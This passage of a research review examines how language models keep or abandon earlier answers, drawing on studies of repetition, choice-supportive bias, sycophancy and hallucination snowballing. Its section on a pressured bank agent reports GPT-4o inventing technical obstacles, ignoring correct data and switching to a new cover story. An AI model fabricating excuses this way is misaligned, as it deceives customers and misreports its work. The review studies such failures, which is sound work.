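Neither the copying procedure nor the formula for $\mathrm{TP}_n$ depends on whether a sentence is true. Random strings and "Answer is A" without a question also gained probability when repeated, though they are neither true nor false. A repeated true claim should therefore gain probability too, so a rise from 0.56 to 0.95 for an invented citation would not show that the model treats its false claims differently from true ones.

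However, repetition may not raise the probability of true and false claims equally. A real citation may have appeared many times in the training data, so it will often start out more probable than an invented one. According to Xu and colleagues, more probable sentences rise in probability faster when repeated, but they also have less room to rise. A fair comparison would use true and false claims that start at about the same probability.

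Repetition can also change how true a model rates a claim, which copying doesn't directly explain. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), four models acted as social media users and read five news feeds that all contained the same statement. The models then rated the truth of that statement and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by 0.98 points for Gemma 3 4B, 1.01 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B. It made no significant difference for GPT-5-nano.

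Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more for statements that had lower ratings when new. The researchers' regression implies that a statement first rated 2 would gain about 1.6 points, and one first rated 6 only about 0.1. Qwen's ratings of importance rose even more than its ratings of truth, so its higher truth ratings may reflect a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher.

A rating is a new number, so some process other than copying the statement must be involved. Commitment to an earlier answer is also an unlikely explanation, because the statements came from other people's posts. For at least some models, the context explanation therefore has to cover more than the copying of words.

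### What copying does not settle

A paraphrase shares fewer tokens with the original, so exact copying should help it less, though it may still benefit somewhat. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that base models have a second set of heads that copy whole words and names by meaning. When they disabled 32 of the heads that copy individual tokens, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. The model could no longer copy strings of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and supply synonyms. A model presumably relies more on token-by-token copying for a made-up name like "Telmarick" than for a familiar one, because it has no stored meaning for the made-up name.

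A correction such as "It was Dr Brandt, not Dr Telmarick" gives the model a competing name to copy after "Dr". It also repeats the false name, which a plain "that's wrong" would not do.

Yan and colleagues describe such cases as a competition between reinforced links, and one of their experiments gives a rough idea of how strong the effect of repetition is. They showed LLaMA-65B five worked multiple-choice questions before a new one. The right answer to all five was D in one version, and the answers were balanced in the other. On new questions whose answer was D, the model scored 77.2% after the repeated D's and 59.5% after the balanced examples. On questions with a different answer, it scored 58.1% after the repeated D's and 64.4% after the balanced examples. Repetition made the model favour D, but it still answered most of the other questions correctly.

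It is also hard to tell from the output alone which process produced a repetition. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) used two kinds of prompt that led Pythia 1.4B, a base model, to repeat identical text. In the first, the repetition arose after an ordinary sentence, while the second prompt already contained the text twice. Probability rose and entropy fell in both cases, but probability started much lower in the second, and the two cases relied on partly different attention heads.

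Finally, copying makes the rest of a claim probable once the model has started it, but does not determine whether the model will start it after a correction. Suppose the user objects and the probability of "Tel" drops from 0.60 to 0.20, while "mar" and "ick" stay at 0.97 and 0.99. The sequence likelihood of the whole name is then about 0.58, roughly twelve times as high as at the first mention, even though the model would begin the false name only one time in five. The score is high almost entirely because of the last two tokens, which copying makes nearly certain whether or not the model has accepted the correction.

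## What changes when a model can see its earlier answer

In an ordinary chat, a model's earlier answers are always part of its input, so you can't tell from the chat alone how much they add to its confidence. In half the conditions of their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and University College London, replaced the earlier answer with "xx" before the model answered again. Researchers can't run quite the same experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said.

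### The two-turn design

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true figure, and Gemma chose correctly about 76% of the time. In the second prompt, the researchers described another language model trained on the same data and stated its accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of ten points. This adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no advice, which was marked "xx". The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could pair any advice with any accuracy. They tested each pairing with Gemma's first answer visible and hidden, for a total of 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

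The researchers read Gemma's confidence from its logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. They took the logits $x_a$ and $x_b$ at the point in the reply where the letter belongs, and computed the confidence in option a as

$$c_a = \frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{e^{x_a/\tau} + e^{x_b/\tau}}.$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, this is the model's ordinary probability, restricted to the two letters. A higher temperature pulls the result towards 50%. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used a temperature of 3.3, which minimized calibration error on 40,000 separate questions. If two logits differ by 6.6, for example, rescaling lowers the confidence from 99.9% to 88%. After rescaling, the calibration error was 0.09 and the AUROC was 0.88.

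They then followed Gemma's confidence in the option it had chosen first, even when it later switched. This confidence can therefore fall below 50%.

### Higher confidence and fewer changes of mind

The overall rates of change, 32.5% with the first answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible, average over agreeing, blank and opposing advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, it never switched after agreeing or blank advice. Opposing advice led it to change its answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the first answer was hidden.

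When its first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma changed its answer in roughly 12% of cases, judging by the other averages. These changes could happen by chance, because the study drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. If those probabilities were close, the second draw could differ from the first. The changes stopped when Gemma could see its first answer.

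A visible answer also raised confidence by 0.21 on average. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal level, so the second prompt itself did not cause the rise. Seeing the answer also gave Gemma no new information about the city that would justify the rise, because the answer had come from the same parameters and the same question. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

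They found the same bias in three other models, using a harder version of the task for the two from OpenAI:

| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Confidence gain from visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Logits unavailable |

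For the Gemma models, confidence and resistance rose together, as the commitment explanation predicts. GPT-4o became more confident when it could see its earlier answer, but not much harder to correct. With blank advice, it changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when the answer was hidden and in only 0.7% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed, it changed its answer almost as often with the answer visible as with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, but a ceiling on the hidden rate would not stop a visible answer from lowering it. It seems more likely that the opposing advice outweighed the visible answer.

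The effect also appears on questions that aren't about latitudes. On a four-option version of SimpleQA, which consists of difficult factual questions, Gemma 3 12B was right only 40.5% of the time. Seeing its earlier answer raised the log-odds it gave that answer by about 1.4, enough to lift its confidence from 50% to about 80%. A statistical model fitted to these results also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics fairly well. The one outlier was DeepSeek 7B, which changed its answer more often after agreeing advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). It evidently couldn't use the advice, so its results provide little evidence either way.

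These headline rates combine right and wrong first answers, so they measure how readily a model changes its answer but not how often it keeps a false one.

### Opposing advice moved the models too far

To judge whether Gemma responded sensibly to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking a. If a is right, the chance was 70%. The ideal confidence in b is then

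$$P(b \mid \text{adviser picks } a) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The ideal observer loses 17 points of confidence but keeps b as its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the observer's confidence would have risen by 10 points, to 90%.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, its confidence in answer b would fall 43 points, to about 37%, and it would switch to answer a. After agreeing advice, the change was only 1.095 times the ideal, which would put its confidence in b at about 91%. The ratio for opposing advice was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

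The exact ratios deserve some caution because the ideal response to an adviser with 50% accuracy is no change, and dividing by a number at or near zero makes a ratio meaningless or very large. The ideal-observer calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, although according to the prompt, both were trained on the same data. In the example above, shared errors would justify an even smaller loss of confidence.

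But the overreaction is visible without any ratio. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy is worthless. Yet when Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, it followed such advice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%.

Seeing its earlier answer didn't eliminate Gemma 3 12B's overreaction to opposing advice. After subtracting the average boost from seeing the answer, the researchers still found a response twice the ideal size. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be quite right. Still, Gemma's overreaction doesn't fit mere stubbornness, which should make a model underreact to opposing advice.

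The two errors can also cancel out. When the models could see their earlier answer and the advice opposed it, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal and Gemma 3 27B's was within 0.01 of it, though GPT-4o's was 0.25 below it. A model whose confidence looks about right after a correction may therefore be giving too much weight to both its own answer and the objection.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they didn't test this. The overreaction may also depend on the task. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over three rounds whether to convict, and they gave too little weight to weak later evidence that contradicted stronger early evidence. The results may be different because the latitude task gave the model a complete rival answer,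 which it could adopt without weighing any evidence.

### Testing for copying

The latitude experiment measures confidence at the point where copying should have the most effect. The first turn contains "My answer is b", and the second reply begins "My final answer is:", so the closest earlier example of what comes next is "b". Hiding the answer removes both this example and any knowledge the model has of having chosen b.

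Other experiments show that a model can be nearly certain of an answer only because the text states it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When asked about its choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability, although it had never chosen anything. Repeating the stated number was the correct response here.

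*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. When researchers masked mentions of the answer in the reasoning, the models' confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed the same. Masking random words had a smaller effect. The mentions had evidently inflated confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

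Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma simply copies its earlier answer by asking it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it could always get right. In one condition, they showed Gemma the wrong answer as if it were its own first answer. Gemma changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. So it did not just repeat whatever answer appeared in its earlier turn.

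This rules out only the simplest form of copying. When the model knows the answer, its knowledge can outweigh an influence from the text that would determine its answer to a question about an obscure city. Even on this trivial task, Gemma kept the planted wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the kinds of advice.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma simply gave more weight to text in the prompt than to facts stored in its parameters. They invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the text. Gemma changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. The bias therefore persisted, but it is unclear whether it was weaker than in the original experiment, because they report no significant difference in their main text but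 a significantly smaller bias in a figure caption.

### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

The study's strongest evidence for commitment comes from a test in which Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared. Copying alone is a poor explanation for that bias, because Gemma could still have copied the visible answer's letter.

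However, the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer. Oddly, this answer had no effect on average, even though Gemma readily followed advice from an adviser described as no better than chance. The prompt's exact wording may have mattered as much as whose answer it was said to be.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a different result. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model released in February 2026, on 100 four-option exam questions that the model got right only some of the time. The model first answered with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then put this text back into the conversation, either as the model's previous turn or as another participant's solution, and asserted in an added note that a different option was correct.

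These are the percentages of initially correct answers that ended up wrong:

| Text before the note | Note alone | Note with a persuasive false argument |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Full answer, as the model's own | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Full answer, as another participant's | 1.0% | 16.1% |

Ni found no reliable difference in how well the earlier answer protected the model under the two labels, though the data can't rule out a difference of about five points. Filler sentences of similar length gave no detectable protection, so a longer conversation doesn't explain the protection from the earlier answer.

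Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers showed each model. They showed Gemma a single letter, which gives no reason to believe the answer, but they showed Qwen an argument, and a good argument supports an answer whoever wrote it. Ni also tried showing only the conclusion, which is closer to the latitude experiment. However, about a fifth of the replies to another participant's conclusion ran out of space, so that comparison can't settle whether it matters more who wrote an answer when no argument comes with it.

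Whether the earlier answer appears as the model's own may matter more when that answer is wrong. A note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when no earlier answer was visible. It corrected 44.8% when Qwen saw its wrong answer labelled as another participant's, and 23.3% when the answer appeared as its own. The note doesn't account for all of the gap between the last two figures, because even without it Qwen corrected 15.7% of wrong answers labelled as another participant's and 8.5% of those shown as its own. After accounting for these self-corrections, seeing the earlier answer reduced the note's success by 40 percentage points when it appeared as the model's own and by 32 when it appeared as another participant's. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

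Studies that change only an answer's label have mostly found little effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models identical answers labelled as their own or another model's. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised the average reliability rating by 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. In a separate test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. That test was too easy to show whether the label affects harder corrections, but it does show that a model can slightly favour answers labelled as its own and still correct them.

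In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), models discussed questions in groups, and some adopted a false answer. When researchers then asked for their own view, the models kept 86.4% of their false answers, whether or not their earlier messages carried their names. Apparently, they didn't need to recognize those messages as their own to keep a false answer. But they could still see the group's apparent consensus, which may have been enough to sustain it.

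### Newer models, with and without an objection

Hiding a model's earlier answer still made a difference in 2026. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Ni reports that it nearly doubled how often models in a group gave in to a unanimous wrong majority. Yet in all four models tested, the fact behind the original answer was still represented in the model's internal activations when it gave in with that answer hidden. Hiding the answer had made the models less likely to answer in line with what they knew, without removing the knowledge itself.

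In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, nine of the models judged whether actions in 240 short stories were wrong or acceptable. The researchers planted a first answer in the conversation and asked again, with or without a user's objection.

If a visible earlier answer had no effect, a model that calls an action acceptable 30% of the time would switch away from a planted "acceptable" 70% of the time. The comparison used stories on which each model gave both answers at different times, and the planted answer was the one that model gave less often. Models switched at about half the expected rate when the planted answer was only a verdict, and at about 40% of the expected rate or slightly less when it included a rationale. Nobody had objected to the planted answer, so the models were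 not defending it against a challenge.

The rationale helped much less once a user disagreed. For answers that the models usually gave anyway, it reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points compared with a bare verdict. Huang and Zhang conclude that holding an answer steady and protecting it under pressure are separate effects. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in the latitude experiment, where seeing its earlier answer prevented nearly all spontaneous changes but few of those that followed opposing advice.

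Moral judgments have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 arithmetic problems with planted derivations, some of them corrupted at one step. The model was less likely to correct a wrong answer when it came with a corrupted derivation than when the wrong value appeared alone. Still, the model corrected corrupted derivations in 57% of replies to one wording of the challenge and 38% of replies to another, while it abandoned true derivations in only 6% and 4%. The true and corrupted derivations had much the same form, so copying can't easily explain the gap. The model must have been responding to the mathematics as well as to the visible answer.

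Ni's experiment also suggests that the content of an objection matters. When Qwen could see its own wrong answer, it accepted only 23.3% of bare corrections, but 71.4% of corrections that explained why the right option was right. With no earlier answer visible, explained corrections succeeded 95.0% of the time. After allowing for self-corrections, their success rate was about seven points lower when the earlier answer was visible. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true loss could be more than 20 points. Seeing its earlier answer clearly made Qwen less likely to accept an unexplained correction, but this is weak evidence of commitment, because a committed model would also resist explained corrections, and Qwen accepted most of them.

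## What happens to confidence after a fabrication

If a model writes that a made-up "Dr Telmarick" first described a rare moss, it may then add where he worked and what else he discovered. These details are new, so the model is inventing them to fit the false premise rather than copying them from earlier text. Copying alone therefore can't fully explain how a false claim affects the text after it.

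### Errors that the same model could recognize

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for false or unsupported output. The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

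In more than 95% of replies, both models began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. But the number and flight questions take several steps to work out, so the first-token answer was often little better than a guess. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Yet when the researchers asked in a new chat whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it was not.

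When asked in the same way about the false claims from the other explanations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognized 87%.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. The correct answer for every supposed factor was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without doing any arithmetic. GPT-4 may have had this tendency, because it also answered "no" to most of the original questions about primes, where the correct answer was always "yes". The senator questions are stronger evidence. GPT-4 had written that John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a new chat it correctly named Bowdoin College.

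So a model can defend a claim that it would reject in a separate chat, and its defence doesn't necessarily show that it would judge the claim true. The context explanation easily accounts for this, because the new chat didn't contain the opening "Yes" or "No". But the experiment doesn't rule out commitment, since nobody gave the models evidence against their claims.

When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 30% or less on the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Many current models reason before answering by default, so we can infer little about them from the 2023 error rates.

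### Measuring disagreement with a stronger model

Zhang, Press and colleagues looked at what the models wrote, not at their token probabilities. In July 2026, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed the probabilities through replies that contained false claims. The study compares each model with a stronger reference model that reads the same text. For a possible next token $x$, their disagreement is

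$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model under study and $p_O$ the probability from the reference. A positive value means that the model finds the token more probable than the reference does.

Two numbers summarize the disagreement over all possible tokens, weighted by $p_M$. The mean gap is the average of $\delta$, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The spread is the standard deviation of $\delta$, and it is large when the two models disagree much more about some tokens than about others. The average squared disagreement splits exactly into these two parts:

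$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Researchers can use the equation to separate two kinds of disagreement and then track them. It holds for any random quantity, so it is not in itself evidence about language models.

Suppose a model is about to write the year in which Dr Telmarick found the moss, and each year is a single token. The model gives 1987 and 1993 a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\delta$ is $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ for 1987 and $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ for 1993. The mean gap is 0.51 and the spread is 1.10. Their squares, 0.26 and 1.21, add up to the average squared disagreement, 1.47.

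The model's entropy is 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this figure, but the spread also requires the reference. Chakrabarti calls the squared spread "risk" and argues that no measure based on the model's own probabilities can detect it directly. The same is true of the mean gap, although entropy is one ingredient of it:

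$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M).$$

Here $H(p_M)$ is the model's entropy, and $H(p_M, p_O)$ measures how surprising the reference would find tokens drawn from the model.

If the model now draws 1993, that year becomes part of the input for every later token. Chakrabarti describes this as the model committing to a guess. "Committing" here means only that the model has written the token and will continue from it, not that it would keep the year if a user produced evidence for 1987.

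### Entropy at the first false claim

Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) write long answers to open-ended factual prompts. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and checked them. Chakrabarti counted the start of the first unsupported claim as the start of the fabrication. This definition is broader than the one used here, because an unsupported claim can also be an ordinary mistake or a true statement that the search didn't confirm.

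Entropy, mean gap and spread all jumped at the first token of the claim and then fell back. In this table, entropy is in nats and the half-lives are in tokens:

| Model | Entropy before | Entropy at first token | Entropy after settling | Half-life of entropy | Half-life of mean gap | Half-life of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
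| Qwen3 4B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

A measure's half-life is the number of tokens it takes to lose half of its excess over the level where it settles. The half-life was at most one token for entropy and roughly three to five for the mean gap and the spread. Once a model has picked a year or a surname, the sentence is often easy to continue, whether or not the choice was right.

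However, entropy settled 11% to 45% above its level before the false claim, so on this measure the models did not become more confident than they had been. Their uncertainty was no longer high enough to stand out, so a detector that looks for high entropy would have to catch the claim at its first token or two.

The spread didn't last long either. With a half-life of 4.6 tokens, only about 5% of the excess is left after 20 tokens. In all four models, the spread settled within 10% of its earlier level. When Chakrabarti replaced the usual reference, Qwen3 14B, with the larger DeepSeek-V3, the half-lives of the mean gap and the spread shrank to between 0.8 and 2.7 tokens. Entropy still fell fastest, but by a smaller margin.

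It is also unclear how much of the pattern is specific to falsehoods. The "before" figures come from the five tokens preceding the claim. But even in a true sentence, the first token of a name or date usually has many plausible alternatives, and the tokens after it have fewer. Some of the jump and the quick recovery would probably appear at the start of true claims too. A fair test would compare true and unsupported claims of the same kind, such as dates of birth.

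The reference model, Qwen3 14B, is also an unreliable standard of truth. About 69% of its claims on these prompts had support, only slightly more than the 65% for the smaller model, Qwen3 8B. The false claim is also part of the reference model's input, so the reference model may continue from it just as the smaller model does. A small disagreement after a fabrication can therefore mean that both models are building on the same false claim.

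### Disagreement among fresh answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. To compute it, Chakrabarti sampled 25 replies to each prompt. A separate language model judged whether each reply supported a given claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy of the proportions of replies in these three categories. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.167 nats, compared with 0.255 on the first.

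Chakrabarti concludes that this kind of detector can no longer detect fabrications after the first one. That is a fair practical warning, since the follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. But it doesn't show that the first fabrication made the model more confident in the next, because the other 24 replies were fresh answers to the original prompt, not continuations of the false claim.

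A simpler explanation is that the later details appeared in only one reply. If the chatbot invents Dr Telmarick in one reply, the other 24 are unlikely to mention the university where he worked. When 24 replies don't address a claim and one supports it, the semantic entropy is about 0.17 nats, close to the average for Qwen3 8B's follow-on claims. The score may therefore be low because the other replies never mentioned the subject, rather than because they agreed about it.

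### Whether one fabrication leads to another

Chakrabarti also measured how often an unsupported claim followed another, using the relative risk

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim unsupported})}{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim supported})}.$$

A model that knows nothing about a topic will get most claims wrong, whatever came before. To reduce this problem, these figures include only replies with both supported and unsupported claims:

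| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Chakrabarti bases the claim that bigger models snowball faster on the relative risk, which rises with model size. In absolute terms, though, an unsupported claim raised the chance of another by 20 or 21 percentage points in each of the three larger models. The ratio kept rising because these models made fewer errors after supported claims. The larger models also made fewer errors after unsupported claims.

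The same applies to errors over a whole reply. The share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end for Qwen3 32B, and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3 0.6B. The relative increase was much steeper for the larger model, but it was still far more reliable at the end of its replies than the smaller model was at the beginning.

Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same thing. A model that knows a scientist's discoveries but not her childhood may get three facts about her childhood wrong in a row, without one mistake causing the next. To test for cause and effect, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities as they wrote. At points where the reference strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, the experiment replaced $p_M$ with

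$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gap. The parameter $\lambda$ reduces the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from the mean, which narrows the spread, and $\nu$ keeps the mean gap where it was.

This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the reply by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. For Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Settings meant to widen the spread gave no such benefit in the four Qwen and OLMo models, so the gain did not come just from disturbing the text. But the study had only 20 to 23 replies for each of those four models. The figures are also for the best setting, which Chakrabarti chose after seeing the results. The new probabilities depend on how the reference rates every token, so some of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti describes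 the result as a ceiling, not a method ready for use.

Another version of the experiment changed only the text between two consecutive unsupported claims. This change prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors, depending on the model and setting. That doesn't clearly show that one error carries over to the next, because the experiment included only cases where the model had originally made the follow-on error, and some of these errors would disappear if the model simply tried again. For Qwen3 8B, a claim after an unsupported one was also unsupported only half the time, so a fresh attempt might be expected to remove about half of the errors. Changing the text removed 33% to 39% of them.

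All these results come from single replies to a single prompt, and Chakrabarti places dialogue outside the study's scope. The results give some reason to expect that errors cluster and that token-level confidence looks normal soon after a fabrication, but they don't measure what happens when a user objects.

### Correct data in the middle of a false story

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, June 2026), a paper by researchers at J.P. Morgan, reports an experiment that comes closer to a correction. GPT-4o played a bank agent that had to help with billing but could not open billing records. Another language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers used nine levels of pressure, numbered 0 to 8. Levels 4 to 7 each ruled out another honest response, such as admitting to being an AI.

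At level 5, the agent began to invent technical obstacles. In one conversation, it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no such module. The researchers then added the customer's real balance and next payment to the agent's context at different points:

| Pressure level | Turn when data arrived | Fabricated turns before | What the agent did with the data | Fabricated turns after |
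|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Used it | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Acknowledged it but still blamed the system | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | Ignored it | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | Ignored it | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | Ignored it | 12 |
| 7 | 15 | 5 | Ignored it | 14 |

Rodríguez and colleagues call this a "point of no return" and suspect that training for consistency makes it hard for the model to retract an established story. They also caution that each row is a single trial, which is a serious limitation because the number of fabrications varied widely between conversations. In eight other 60-turn sessions at the same two pressure levels, the number of turns in which the agent fabricated ranged from zero, in two sessions, to 30.

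At level 7, the instructions also forbade the agent to retract earlier claims, so it may have failed to use the data simply because it was following instructions. The four trials at level 5 are more informative, but the conversations with more fabrications were also longer. To separate the effect of fabrication from that of length, the researchers would have to supply the data late in a conversation without fabrications.

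No one told the agent that its story was false. The data only appeared in its context, so ignoring it isn't quite the same as persisting after a correction. At the highest pressure level, the simulated customer did challenge the agent's excuses, for instance by pointing out that the bank's status page showed no problems. The agent then replaced its specific technical claims with a single cover story that was equally unfounded. This suggests that a challenge can change the details of a fabrication without ending it.

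The researchers identified fabrications from the wording of the replies, using pattern matching and other language models. Their results therefore don't show whether the agent's token-level confidence rose as the story went on, or whether that confidence would have predicted which trials ended in recovery.

### When the supplied fact is true

True information can also prompt a model to invent missing facts. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (April 2026) reported that one correct fact can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The main experiment used 160 questions that each required a chain of three facts. For example, to find where a film director's spouse was born, a model needs to identify the director, then the spouse, then the birthplace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered using retrieved documents, and the prompt also included zero to three of the necessary facts.

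Lathkar then computed an AUROC, unusually counting a question as positive if a more elaborate search method, which links facts in a graph, had produced a better answer than the simple one. A score above 0.5 means that the model tended to sound more confident on these questions than on the others. With zero, one, two and three facts, the scores were 0.613, 0.656, 0.595 and 0.536.

The rise with one fact fits the idea that a partial answer makes the model more likely to fill in the rest. But the score could also rise without any confident errors, because the experiment kept the same positive questions throughout, even when a supplied fact improved the model's answer. If the fact turned a hesitant wrong answer into a confident right one, the score would go up.

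The confidence measure is another problem. Answers with fewer hedges and more names counted as more confident, so a prompt that supplies a name could raise measured confidence just by giving the model a name to repeat. The choice of measure also matters a good deal. For GPT-4o with one added fact, the score was 0.564 when confidence was based on the answer's wording and 0.684 when it was based on the model's own rating.

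The increase from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small for 160 questions. Lathkar tested whether each score differed from 0.5, but not whether the two scores differed from each other. With Claude Haiku, the peak came at two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise after one fact. Anchored confabulation is plausible and deserves a direct test, in which researchers count the answers that are both confident and wrong at each step.

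### Errors over three turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that shows how error rates change over an ordinary conversation. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, another model asked a natural follow-up question, for three turns in total. The models being tested had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge looked up the sources and checked both that the reference was correct and that it supported the claim. For programming, the judge checked whole replies for things like nonexistent software packages.

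The models tested were mostly from late 2025. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 60.0% across the four subjects, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 averaged 53.8%. With web search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. Invented sources accounted for a minority of the errors. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 without web search gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims, but for 83.9% of its claims the cited source didn't support the content.

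Error rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later. Across the seven models compared, 137 of 1,860 did, or about 7%. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

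The models repeated some false references but dropped most of them, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Earlier mistakes could still have led to new ones, as with GPT-4's invented factors, but the follow-up questions may also have become harder. Fan and colleagues give a similar reason for the fall in programming, where conversations usually began with a broad request and then narrowed to a specific function or bug. Researchers could measure how much the earlier mistakes contributed by correcting the first reply in half of the conversations and asking the same follow-up questions in both halves.

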